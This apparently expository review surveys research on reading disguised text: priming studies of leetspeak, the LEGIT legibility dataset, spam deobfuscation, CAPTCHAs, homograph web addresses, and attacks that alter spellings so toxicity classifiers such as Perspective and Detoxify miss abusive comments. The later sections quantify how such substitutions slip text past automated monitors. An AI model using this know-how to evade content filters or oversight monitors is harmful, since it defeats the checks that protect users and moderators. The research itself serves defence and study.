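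Of the three unhelpful primes, wrong symbols did the least harm and wrong letters the most, though the difference between wrong letters and wrong digits was only marginally significant. This makes sense if readers take a wrong letter, unlike a percent sign, as evidence for a different word.

### Why 4 passes for A and H does not

If shape is what matters, a letter that looks like A should work as well as a digit that looks like A. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, tested both kinds of look-alike on 37 Australian students, using 120 seven-letter words. Earlier experiments had shown both the prime and the word in capitals, which was a weakness because it gave them more shapes in common. This study showed the prime in capitals and the word in lower case.

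People recognised "abandon" in 509 milliseconds after 484NDON and 530 after 676NDON, a clear advantage for similar digits. After HRHNDON, which has similar letters, they took 519 milliseconds, and after DWDNDON, which has dissimilar ones, 527. That difference of 8 milliseconds could be chance. (The word itself as prime gave 504, and an unrelated word 557.)

To check whether 4 simply looks more like A than H does, the researchers flashed single characters and asked people which of two they had seen. People confused the similar digits with the original letters in 43.5% of trials and the similar letters with them in 44.2%, so the test gave no sign that the digits look more like the originals. The test is fairly weak, though, because people also made errors in about 41% of trials with the dissimilar characters.

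Kinoshita and colleagues explain the result by competition. The letter that best fits the shape 4 is A. The letter that best fits the shape H is H. Suppose that a reader considers only letters, and finds them all equally likely beforehand. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a shape is an A is then

fit to A ÷ (fit to A + fit to all other letters).

The numbers below are only for illustration. They make 4 and H resemble A equally well, and 6 and D equally badly.

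| Character in place of A | Fit to A | Fit to all other letters | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| H | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.02 | 1.38 | 0.01 |

The only difference between the digits and the letters is that H and D each fit themselves perfectly, which adds 1.00 to the third column. This shrinks the similar character's advantage from 0.70 to 0.20. A digit adds nothing to that column because someone deciding whether a string is a word has no reason to consider digits.

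Another possible explanation is that the brain's letter detectors permanently suppress one another, and suppress digits less. The two accounts predict different results when nobody needs to tell A from H. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015), in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition*, showed 47 people a string such as ABI, then a masked prime, then a second string, and asked whether the two strings matched. For one group, the non-matching strings contained letters such as H, R and L, so these people had to tell H from A, and HRL was no better a prime for ABI than DWG was. For the other group, the non-matching strings used entirely different letters, and people responded 30 milliseconds faster after HRL than after DWG. Similar digits helped both groups, by 41 and 47 milliseconds. Permanent suppression can't easily explain why similar letters helped only the second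 group.

Letters can also stand in for other letters in an ordinary word task if they look very similar. In *Can I Order a Burger at rnacdonalds.com?*, Marcet and Perea (2018) describe their earlier experiment, in which people recognised DENTIST faster after "dentjst" than after "dentgst". This seems to conflict with the result for HRHNDON, but the results probably differ because "dentjst" has one wrong letter while HRHNDON has three, and because j looks more like i than H looks like A.

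People can read a 4 as an A and still register the number four. In *Is VIRTU4L Larger Than VIR7UAL?*, García-Orza, Comesaña and colleagues (2016) showed 35 people two versions of the same word, one in 20-point type and one in 21-point, and asked which was larger. The digits were irrelevant to the task, but people answered faster when the larger type went with the higher digit. In a second experiment, how common the word was also affected the answers, which suggests that people were reading VIRTU4L as "virtual" while registering the number. Perea and colleagues had suggested that the brain might never access the number, but their experiment showed the digits for only 50 milliseconds, compared with up to a second and a half here, so the results don't quite contradict each other. People evidently retain information that normalisation software discards when it turns every 4 into an A.

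### From a prime to a passage

Masked priming shows that M4T3R14L activates MATERIAL very early, without deliberate decoding or any training in leetspeak. It doesn't show that people read leetspeak as fast as normal text, because nobody in these experiments had to read it. They responded to a normal word, and the prime only had to speed up that response by a few hundredths of a second. The primes were also in capitals, which suited the digits, since 4 looks like A but not much like a. Perea and colleagues suspected that several digits in a row would work less well.

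People read sentences more slowly in leetspeak than in lower case, capitals or mixed case, according to *Age-Related Differences in Processing Unconventional Text Formats* (2026), which tested 303 adults aged 18 to 84 on five-word sentences. Leetspeak slowed older readers more than younger ones. It reduced accuracy only slightly, so *h* probably stays close to 1 for short, simple sentences. Digits slow sentence reading more than letter-like symbols do, especially at the beginning of a word, although the two work equally well as primes. Priming is therefore good evidence that readers can get from the altered word to the original, but poor evidence of how much effort a page of such words would take.

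### Letters that merge, bend or carry extra marks

Readers can also mistake two letters for one, as when they read "rn" as "m". Marcet and Perea used "docurnento" as a prime for DOCUMENTO, the Spanish for "document", and "presiclente" for PRESIDENTE. In Tahoma, a font with narrow spacing, people responded 19 milliseconds faster after such primes than after controls such as "docusnento", and only 3 milliseconds slower than after the correctly spelled word. In Calibri, which has wider spacing, the advantage over the controls fell to 10 milliseconds.

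The result shows that in the first moments of reading, people are unsure even how many letters there are. It also shows that legibility depends partly on the font, which the writer of an online message often doesn't control.

Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet (2023), in *Breaking the boundaries*, tried the reverse and joined two letters into one new shape, for example the "ir" in "virtual". In the first experiment, the joined form worked as well as the normal word as a prime, and 10 milliseconds better than "vrtual", which lacks the i. In the second, it worked no better than "vitual", which lacks the r. The simplest explanation is that people saw the i, with its distinctive dot, and recognized the word without the r, rather than recovering both letters from one shape. The first experiment also had little room to show a difference, since the normal word beat "vrtual" by only 4 milliseconds.

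Readers also tolerate warped letters. CAPTCHAs are distorted-text puzzles that websites use to try to keep out automated programs. In *Deciphering CAPTCHAs* (2012), Hannagan, Ktori and colleagues report that people processed words from these puzzles efficiently even as masked primes, which appear too briefly for slow guesswork. Earlier work found that accents that don't belong to a word, as in *ãmîgô* for *amigo*, barely slow reading. Duñabeitia, Perea and Labusch set out to explain this finding in *Rëâdīńg wõrdš wîth ōrńåmêńtš* (2023).

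Tilted letters are harder to read. In *Reading sentences of words with rotated letters*, Blythe, Juhasz and colleagues (2019) turned each letter by 30 or 60 degrees, and the larger rotations slowed people especially on rare words. Readers seem to compensate for distorted letters partly by using their knowledge of which words are likely. If the same holds for digits and look-alikes, an unusual name or technical term will be harder to read than the ordinary words around it.

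### Where legibility ends

Response times show that a reader has slowed down, but not the point at which a word becomes unreadable. To find that point, Seth and colleagues built LEGIT, a collection of human judgements on 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters. They replaced some or all of the letters in each word with similarly shaped characters from over 100 scripts.

Annotators saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, without the original. They could say that one was easier to read, that both were equally legible, or that neither was legible. Comparing two versions consistently is easier than scoring each on a scale. The researchers counted a preferred version as legible and drew no conclusion about the other. They collected the judgements in three rounds and made the two versions harder to choose between each time, so that more of the words would lie near the limit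 of legibility.

The 150 annotators spent roughly two seconds on each pair. Quality checks had removed many others, including 686 who failed the first check. Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three agreed on 49.1% of pairs, and only two agreed on 43.6%. The researchers dropped the remaining 7.3%, on which all three gave different answers.

All three annotators in Seth and colleagues' study agreed on 49.1% of pairs, whereas choosing at random among the four answers would produce full agreement on only 6.25%. People therefore largely share a sense of what is legible, though they often disagree near the limit. Seth and colleagues stress that at least two annotators agreed on 92.7% of pairs, but this is a weaker measure because random choice would produce that result 62.5% of the time.

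LEGIT's annotators never had to write down the word, so LEGIT records only whether people thought they could read it, and some may have had the wrong word in mind. The researchers left out three-letter words for this reason, since an altered "man" that looks like "ban" would seem perfectly legible. Asking people to write out the original text avoids the problem. Eger and colleagues did this with sentences in their 2019 study of VIPER, a program that replaces characters in text with similar ones.

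### Predicting legibility

Seth and colleagues tried to predict the judgements from the share of letters changed and how far down a list of look-alikes the new characters ranked. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of "legible" predictions that are right with the share of legible words identified, and has a maximum of 1. The result was 0.665, slightly worse than the 0.677 from calling every word legible.

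F1 slightly understates how well the two numbers predict legibility, because it gives a high score to a model that always answers "legible". Predictions based on the two numbers were correct 68% of the time, against 51% for always answering "legible", and they identified the more legible of two versions 74% of the time. They fail mainly on heavily altered words, with an F1 of only 0.256 when more than 40% of the letters had changed.

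Rayner and Kaiser's results suggest why. "Qroblem" and "fyoblem" are both altered at the beginning, but one takes far longer to read. A count of changes doesn't record where they are, and a general measure of distance doesn't account for whether a particular character suggests the wrong letter. LEGIT's design probably also makes counting look worse, since the later rounds concentrated on close cases.

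Models that took account of the actual characters did much better:

| Method | F1 for legible or not | Correct choice of the more legible version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share and distance of changes | 0.665 | 74.4% |
| Comparison of the characters' pixels, no training on words | 0.845 | 79.0% |
| ByT5, a language model that reads bytes | 0.890 | 76.2% |
| TrOCR, a model that reads images of text | 0.905 | 85.8% |

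The ByT5 row is for the smaller of two versions. ByT5 never saw the shapes of the characters, so its success suggests that it had learned from web text which characters people substitute for which letters. It was worse than TrOCR at judging degrees of legibility. TrOCR's F1 was 0.96 on words where all three annotators agreed and 0.85 where only two did, so many of its errors were on words that people also disagreed about.

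TrOCR succeeded only after training on the judgements. Before that, it copied "Mex!(0" character by character, where a person would read "Mexico". Even the trained models had an advantage over a monitor because they received the original word along with the altered one. They could classify the altered word as readable or not but couldn't recover the original from it.

### Legible to people, hard for the machines of the time

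Seth and colleagues then altered 2,000 Wikipedia comments, using the trained TrOCR to keep the words legible. They tested Detoxify, a 2020 toxicity classifier that was among the best of its time, on the altered comments. Its performance fell more than on text altered with VIPER's look-alikes, especially when only a small share of the letters had changed. VIPER's text also became very hard to read when most letters were changed, so a classifier's failure on it would be weak evidence of a real threat. Nobody checked all 2,000 altered comments by eye for legibility, but in the LEGIT test set, annotators could read about nine in ten of the words that TrOCR accepted.

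Added accents hardly affected Detoxify because its tokenizer removed most of them before the text reached the classifier, turning "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". Accents barely trouble human readers either, though for different reasons.

Finally, the researchers tested whether GPT-3, then among the leading language models, could recover the original words. They gave it 1,000 altered words from LEGIT that annotators had called legible, in batches of ten with four already solved. They accepted any answer with the right stem, so "reading" counted for "reads". GPT-3 got fewer words right as more letters changed, and it did worse on LEGIT's versions than on VIPER's versions of the same words. Lightly altered words from LEGIT were about as hard for it as words in which VIPER had changed every letter.

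This comparison somewhat overstates the gap between people and GPT-3, because the model had to produce the right word while the people only had to say they could read it. Both machines are also several generations old, so the results describe the gap in early 2023.

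## Spam filters, CAPTCHAs and look-alike web addresses before 2017

Differences between how people and machines read text mattered in practice well before language models. In the early 2000s, spammers disguised words to get past email filters, and websites showed visitors distorted words to keep automated programs out. Security researchers also warned that fraudsters could use look-alike letters to imitate trusted sites' addresses.

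### Disguised words in spam

The simplest spam filter searches each email for words on a list. A word-frequency filter instead learns from emails that people have already sorted. The standard method, naive Bayes, starts with the odds that any email is spam, then multiplies them for each word in the message by

P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | ordinary email).

If a product name appears in 2% of spam and 0.01% of ordinary email, it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 200. But a filter that has never seen a particular spelling has no counts for it, so a disguised name multiplies the odds by about 1. Adding a space inside the name also works, because the filter then counts two meaningless fragments.

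A filter can learn a new spelling from enough examples, but by then the spammer may be using another one. If each letter of a six-letter word such as "bakery" has five possible forms, the word has 5⁶ = 15,625 spellings, even without added punctuation. Sharma and Lewis point out in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* (2006) that filters therefore need constant updates and lag behind the spam. Hand-written patterns did little better. Rules from a generator for SpamAssassin, a popular filter, missed 6 of 12 disguised words that Lee and Ng list in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005).

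### Recovering the intended words

Lee and Ng's solution was to recover the original words first and let an ordinary filter judge the result. A hidden Markov model treats what it observes as the output of a process that it can't see. Here the hidden process is a writer spelling out an intended word and sometimes altering it on the way. Given the string "b4k*er", the method works like this:

1. It stores the dictionary as a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch. "Baker" and "baked" separate only at the last letter. The real dictionary had 45,475 words, which made a tree of 110,919 states.
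2. It gives each step along the tree a probability, based on how often the words on that branch occur in email. The writer may also stay on a letter and add an extra character, such as the asterisk, or skip a letter.
3. It estimates how likely each character is to stand for each intended letter, using similarities in shape and sound. It can therefore handle some substitutions that never appeared in its 160 lines of training text.
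4. It finds the most probable path through the tree with the Viterbi algorithm, which saves work by keeping only the best route to each state after each character.

Suppose that the dictionary contains only three words. The numbers below are for illustration.

| Word | Share of use | Chance of "4" for the second letter | Chance of "r" for the last letter | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
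| baker | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0225 |
| biker | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.00018 |
| baked | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000015 |

The remaining characters affect all three words equally, so they cancel out. "Baker" is 125 times as probable as "biker" and gets 99% of the total probability. Kinoshita and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why people read 4 as A, but here it applies to whole words.

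On real spam, the model recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It did best on words with inserted characters (96%) and worst on those with substituted ones (91%). Most of this accuracy came from the dictionary, since a version without information about the shapes or sounds of characters still recovered 93.1%. However, only about a fifth of the disguised words had substituted characters, so this test could show little benefit from shape information.

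The model also damaged normal text. The test emails contained 3,956 undisguised words, and Lee and Ng's totals imply that it got 210 of them wrong, about 5%. For example, it changed "dieting" to "editing" and "corvette" to "corbett". Letting the model spell words outside the dictionary cut these errors to 145, but also lowered the share of disguised words it recovered to 92.0%. The model also processed each word without using the rest of the sentence, and in one email it changed "we can guarantee" to "the cuban guarantee". Errors like these probably matter little to a spam filter, and Lee and Ng never saw the model turn an innocent word into a typical spam word.

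They also tried to detect disguise without decoding it, since a disguised email is very likely to be spam. A classifier using features such as word length and the number of unknown words classified 70% of lines correctly. Half the test lines were disguised, so its reported errors mean it missed 44% of the disguised lines and flagged 16% of the normal ones. A version using two hidden Markov models reached 84%. Ordinary email is full of typing errors, emoticons and odd web addresses, a problem that *SinoGlyphBench* warned of two decades later.

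Speed was a more serious obstacle because, even after optimisation, the model processed only 240 characters per second, so a 2,400-character email took ten seconds. *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (2007) used far fewer states and kept accuracy high. *WordAdjust* (Sørensen and Larsen, 2008) described a similar repair step for SpamAssassin that handled look-alike characters, scrambled letters and misspellings.

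### A test that only people could pass

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) uses this story to explain why websites need a test that people can pass and programs can't. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

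Starting in 1997, the search engine AltaVista used a forerunner of the CAPTCHA to stop programs from submitting web addresses. Yahoo used a test designed by von Ahn and colleagues, in which anyone opening a free email account had to type a distorted word.

Under the formal definition of a CAPTCHA, at least a share *α* of people must have a chance above *β* of passing, and any program with a chance above *η* must provide a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The test's code is public and only its random choices are secret, so nobody can beat it just by obtaining a hidden list of answers.

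Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a win-win, because either the test works or someone has solved a useful problem in AI. They also showed that a site can widen any gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If people pass 90% of the time and a program 10%, requiring two passes out of three raises the human rate to 97.2% and lowers the program's to 2.8%. Repetition takes more of people's time, though, and it favours programs once they pass more often than people do.

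### How programs caught up

A program can defeat a CAPTCHA even if it reads far worse than a person, because it can try again at almost no cost. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues suggested in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005) that people should pass about 90% of the time and programs no more than once in 10,000 tries. They based the limit for programs on the cost of hiring people to solve the tests instead.

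Yahoo's first test never met that standard because it used only about 561 words, so a random guess would succeed nearly 18 times as often as the limit allowed. In *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik reported a program that identified the word 92% of the time.

Chellapilla and colleagues then tested a more general approach on six CAPTCHAs in real use. Their programs first located the letters and then identified each one with a neural network. The chance of solving a CAPTCHA is the chance of locating the letters, multiplied once for each letter by the chance of reading it correctly. For the seven-letter CAPTCHA used by the email service Mailblocks, this is 0.888 × 0.959⁷ = 0.662.

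| CAPTCHA | Letters located correctly | Single letter read correctly | Average length | Whole test solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.2 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

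Even the two strongest CAPTCHAs let programs through about 490 times as often as the limit allowed. They were stronger almost entirely because the programs struggled to find where one letter ended and the next began, which was much harder for them than reading the letters.

In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005), the same group tested 44 people and a neural network on the same kinds of images, which showed single letters and digits warped or covered with lines. The network did as well as the people or better in all seven experiments. With strong local warping, which ripples the outline of a letter, people did poorly while the network still read over 96% of the characters correctly.

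The comparison favoured the network, which had trained on 90,000 examples for each experiment, while the people had no comparable practice. The people also saw each character alone, so they couldn't use their knowledge of words. However, that knowledge wouldn't have helped with the many CAPTCHAs that used random letters, and an attacker could train a program on as many examples as needed.

Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs should rely on making letters hard to separate. They also expected fewer tests to remain easy for people and hard for programs, because computers would improve and people probably wouldn't. By 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*.

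Searles and colleagues also measured how well people did. They gave each distorted text to three people and used agreement between at least two of them as a stand-in for accuracy:

| Reader | Text | Accuracy | Accuracy ignoring capitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Simple | 84% | 93% |
| People | Partly covered | 50% | 73% |
| People | Moving | 62% | 90% |
| Best programs | Distorted text in earlier studies | 99.8% | |

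People took 9 to 15 seconds, and programs took less than one. The programs' accuracy and speed come from different studies, and none of the programs took the same tests as the people, but the difference is too large for this to reverse the result.

Text CAPTCHAs had already become uncommon by then. Searles and colleagues found them on 14 of 200 popular websites. Google's reCAPTCHA, which analyses users' behaviour and may also show them pictures, was on 68. Since then, general-purpose AI models have made it unnecessary to build a special program to solve each test. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) reports that these models read distorted text accurately, and *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that they also solve many picture-recognition tests about as quickly and cheaply as people. Designers are now looking for other images that models misread, but in *GestaltBench* (2026) people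 did better on some kinds of image and a model did better on another.

Machines can now read distorted text, so text CAPTCHAs no longer separate people from programs. The second half of the win-win argument, that breaking CAPTCHAs would advance AI, has largely come true. A monitor can use the same ability to read distorted text.

### Addresses that deceive people

Look-alike web addresses fool the person reading them. In April 2000 an anonymous website copied the look of Bloomberg's news service and reported that PairGain Technologies would soon be bought for about twice its market value. The link showed only a numerical address, but many readers believed the story. PairGain's shares rose 31% and then fell sharply.

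Gabrilovich and Gontmakher (2002) warned in *The Homograph Attack* that a future hoax could use a far more convincing web address. Internet standards bodies were preparing to allow addresses in non-Latin alphabets, which many people needed, but several Russian letters look exactly like Latin ones. To demonstrate the danger, the pair registered a look-alike of "microsoft.com" containing Russian letters.

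They also imagined an attacker who registers a look-alike of a bank's address and plants links to it on popular websites. The false site passes everything on to the real bank, so customers notice nothing while the attacker collects their passwords. Anyone who bookmarks the false address could keep using it for years.

The system that looks up web addresses uses basic Latin characters, so browsers convert "öbb.at" to "xn--bb-eka.at" before sending it. As a defence against look-alike addresses, a browser can show the user the coded version of a suspicious name instead of the readable one, so that it no longer looks like the address it imitates.

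Browsers then had to decide which names were suspicious. At first, Firefox displayed non-Latin names normally only if the ending of the address (the last part, such as ".com") was on an approved list. The list had 21 endings at the time of a statement published in CircleID's *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox in Response to IDN Homographs*. To get an ending approved, the registry that managed it had to apply and show that it had rules against imitation. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, this protected users fairly well but stopped legitimate names from displaying properly under many other endings.

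In 2012 Firefox added a rule that it would also display a name normally if all its letters came from one script or from an approved combination. Latin could not mix with Cyrillic or Greek. Chrome later adopted similar rules. Chromium's developers found that their version would show 48 of about 200,000 existing names under ".xyz" in coded form, and 3 of about 25,000 under ".jp". The false-positive rate was therefore very low, even if every one of those names was innocent.

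These rules missed names written entirely in look-alike letters from one script. Mozilla knew this but argued that only registries could check names properly, and that browsers shouldn't treat other scripts as inferior to Latin. In April 2017 a security enthusiast, Xudong Zheng, registered an imitation of "apple.com" written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Chrome, Firefox and Opera did not flag it, as Malwarebytes' *Out of character* (2017) recounts.

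Chrome now checks for this case. It also compares domain names with those of popular websites, using a Unicode procedure that converts look-alike characters to a common form. If a name matches one of the top 500 sites or a site the user has recently visited, Chrome can block the page and show a warning. This comparison catches imitations that look normal on their own, but it can't protect a small site the user has never visited.

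### Who is misled and what it costs

The three cases differ in who benefits from the gap between human and machine reading.

| | Disguised spam | Text CAPTCHA | Look-alike address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writer | Spammer | Website | Fraudster |
| What the writer wants people to do | Recover the words | Recover the word | Mistake the address for another |
| Who fails if the writer succeeds | The filter | The program | The person |
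| Effect of better machine reading | Helps the recipient | Defeats the test | Helps the browser warn the person |

A spammer wants a high *h*(1 − *d*), the chance that a message gets past the filter and its reader understands it, but can tolerate a low one because sending more messages costs so little. Chellapilla and colleagues put the minimum cost of a spam email, or the revenue from it, at around 0.0025 cents. Wrongly blocking an email may do much more harm than missing a spam email, which usually takes up a moment of the recipient's attention.

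A program that misreads a CAPTCHA loses almost nothing, but a person has to spend another 10 seconds or so on a new one and may leave the website instead. In Searles and colleagues' CAPTCHA experiments, 30% of participants gave up before finishing, even though they were being paid.

A look-alike address can do serious harm if a user misreads it just once. Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006), in *Cutting through the Confusion*, call the address the first and most important sign of whom a user is dealing with. Exact matching makes a word list miss "b4ker", but it helps against look-alike addresses. A password manager checks the exact address, so it won't automatically fill in a bank password on a look-alike site, even if the address fools the customer.

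## Neural classifiers fail on text that people recover, 2017 to 2023

The neural classifiers that followed word-frequency filters can take a whole sentence into account, but from 2017 researchers showed that small changes to a few words could still make them misclassify text.

### What an altered word becomes

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, built mostly from correctly spelled text. One common method takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, then does the same with the rest. The table shows this method applied to "baker", using a small vocabulary that contains "baker", "ker", "ka", "er", the single Latin letters and the digits. The vocabulary and its numbering are only for illustration.

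| Change | String | Tokens | Token numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | baker | baker | 6201 |
| Transposition | bkaer | b, ka, er | 14, 310, 52 |
| Digit | b4ker | b, 4, ker | 14, 9, 488 |
| Homoglyph (Cyrillic а) | bаker | b, unknown, ker | 14, 0, 488 |

Some tokenizers mark the whole word containing the homoglyph as unknown, and those that work on bytes split the Cyrillic letter into its two bytes. In every case, the classifier no longer receives the number for "baker".

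The classifier then looks up a vector, a list of values learned in training, for each token. Nothing in this step connects the vector for "baker" with the vectors for "b", "4" and "ker". Even when the parts of a word are spelled correctly, their combined vector may be far from the vector for the whole word. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, found an angle of 78 degrees between the vector for "assignment" and the one composed from "assign" and "ment". An angle of 90 degrees would mean the two were unrelated.

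A model that reads tokens also doesn't directly see the letters inside them. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), a small token-based language model could spell only 51.7% of real words but 99.1% of random strings, probably because a tokenizer cuts a random string into very short pieces, which leaves the letters exposed. A model of the same size that read bytes spelled 99.8% of the real words. Size also helps, as the largest token-based model in the comparison, with 3 billion parameters, reached 81.8%.

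A classifier learns about a token only from examples that contain it. Suppose that a simple one decides whether a post is about baking by adding up a weight for each token, starting from −1.5. "Baker" turns up constantly in posts about baking and earns a weight of 3. The pieces "b", "4" and "ker" turn up in all sorts of posts and have weights near zero. The classifier converts the total *s* into a probability with

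1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)).

Changing "baker" to "b4ker" lowers the post's total from 1.5 to −1.5 and its probability from 82% to 18%. A neural classifier also uses combinations of tokens, so it might still identify the topic from "loaves" and "oven". Misspellings do the most damage when the classification depends on one or two words, as it often does with insults.

### Perspective's toxicity scores

In early 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. They defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. They had trained Perspective on millions of comments rated by panels of ten people. The New York Times planned to use it to do a first sort of all its readers' comments.

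Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine toxic phrases from Perspective's demonstration website. They made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the abusive words and checked how this affected the score. They also tried adding "not" without changing the spelling, which turns "they're stupid" into "they're not stupid".

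| Version of the nine phrases | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| Abusive words altered | 2% | 14% | 20% |
| "Not" added | 65% | 76% | 84% |

A monitor with any cut-off between 20% and 65% would have passed all nine disguised phrases and flagged all nine negated ones. Perspective's scores evidently depended on the presence of particular words, much like those of the example baking classifier.

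Nine phrases are too few to establish a false-negative rate. In the attack that Hosseini and colleagues describe, a writer can also keep trying changes until the score falls, so the figures show what a persistent writer could achieve. Perspective was somewhat more robust to random changes to toxic words. The researchers did not test human readers, but most of the changes affected only a letter or a punctuation mark in each word, and the reading experiments leave little doubt that people would understand the altered phrases.

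### Translation of misspelled text

Machine translation offers a harder test than toxicity scoring, because the system has to use nearly every word. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave three systems damaged text and scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation and has a maximum of 100. These are the results from German into English:

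| System | What it reads | Clean text | Real misspellings | One swap per word | One wrong key per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nematus | Pieces of words | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| char2char | Single characters | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| charCNN | Words built up from characters | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 |

The swaps left the first and last letters in place and affected every word of at least four letters. Rayner and colleagues found that similar swaps in fewer of the words slowed readers only a little. The real misspellings came from collections of errors by Wikipedia editors and language learners. These collections covered only about 40% of the German words, which partly explains why the real misspellings did less harm than the swaps.

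The two character-based systems did better than Nematus on damaged text but still failed badly, so tokenization is only part of the problem. All three systems were trained on clean text, and even a system that processes every letter of "bkaer" must still learn to connect it with "baker".

One way to make a model tolerate scrambled letters is to ignore their order. Belinkov and Bisk built a system that represented each word by the average of its letters' vectors, which makes "baker" and "bkaer" identical. In French it scored 34.3 however the letters were arranged, while charCNN scored 42.5 on clean text and 10.5 on text with swapped letters. But the averaging system scored only 4.3 when each word contained a wrong letter.

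Training on damaged text helped mainly with the same kind of damage. After training on wrong keys, the averaging system scored 29.8 on French text with wrong keys but only 13.2 on real misspellings. After training on real misspellings, it scored 27.5 on those and 5.3 on wrong keys. Training on wrong keys, real misspellings and random letter order together reduced its score to about 3 on everything, though charCNN could learn several kinds of damage at once.

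Real misspellings cut Google Translate's German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting a spell checker's first suggestions raised it to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible forms, spell-checking lowered the score slightly.

The evidence about people is much thinner. One native German speaker, who had never seen the Cambridge email, easily translated a scrambled German version of it. Nematus left most of the words in scrambled German, and char2char wrote repeatedly that Cambridge was one of the most important features of Cambridge. The person and the machines did the same task, so the comparison is fair, but the email is unusually easy for people to unscramble.

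### VIPER and its six readers

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested more people on a wider range of damage. Their program VIPER, short for "Visual Perturber", goes through a text and replaces each character with probability *p*. It chooses the new character from a list of similar ones among the first 30,000 in Unicode. The researchers drew up the lists in three ways:

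- By image. They drew each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and compared the 576 brightness values. This finds anything with a similar shape, so an "h" can become a "b".
- By name. Unicode gives every character a descriptive name, such as "Latin small letter a with grave". The list for "a" contains other characters whose names refer to a small "a", including some that look rather different.
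- By hand. They chose one version of each letter with an added mark, such as "ĉ" for "c".

Six university employees and students with native or near-native English received news sentences and typed what they thought the originals were. The researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each answer into the original and divided that number by the length of the longer string. Typing "biker" for "baker" would give an error rate of 1 in 5, or 20%.

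Even with 80% of the characters replaced, the annotators recovered at least 93% of the text on average, whichever list of replacements VIPER used. Added marks barely affected them. They reproduced 75% of those sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered sentences, because they made typing mistakes or used the wrong quotation marks even when nothing had been changed. Replacements chosen by image were the hardest to read, partly because they could turn one letter into another and partly because they also changed numbers, which readers usually can't guess from the rest of the sentence the way they can guess words.

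People who recover 93% of characters can recover a smaller share of words. If their errors were independent, they would get a five-letter word right only 0.93⁵ = 70% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who misreads a word tends to get several of its letters wrong.

The models did four other tasks on text with replacements chosen by name or by hand. The table shows each model's drop in score, relative to its score on clean text, for replacements chosen by name.

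| Task | What the model had to do | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pronunciation | Turn a written word into sounds | 40% with 10% of characters replaced |
| Word classes | Label each word as a noun, verb and so on | Over 40% with 40% replaced |
| Chunking | Group words into phrases | Larger than for word classes |
| Toxic comments | Apply labels such as "threat" or "insult" | 30%, but only with 90% replaced |

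The largest loss in any task and setting was 82%. With 40% of characters replaced, only about 8% of five-letter words stay intact (0.6⁵), so a model that relies on familiar words has few left to use. A comment can still be recognisably toxic if a few of its words survive.

The loss on toxic comments is larger than it looks because a model that guesses would still score 50%. The score is the chance that the model rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. If a model scored 95% on clean text, a relative loss of 30% would lower its score to 66.5% and remove almost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

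VIPER altered characters at random, without targeting offensive words or querying the model. Even so, replacing 10% of the characters lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments and raised that of only 3.2% of harmless ones. In 55% of the successful cases, the altered words included one from a list of 20 offensive terms. A monitor could still block a comment with a lowered score if the score stayed above the cut-off.

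Eger and colleagues also checked which characters their main language model represented as similar. The model read text character by character and had trained on a billion words, but the characters it placed closest to "A", "e" and "i" were mostly unrelated Chinese ones. It could not have learned from clean English text that "â" looks like "a".

### Three shields

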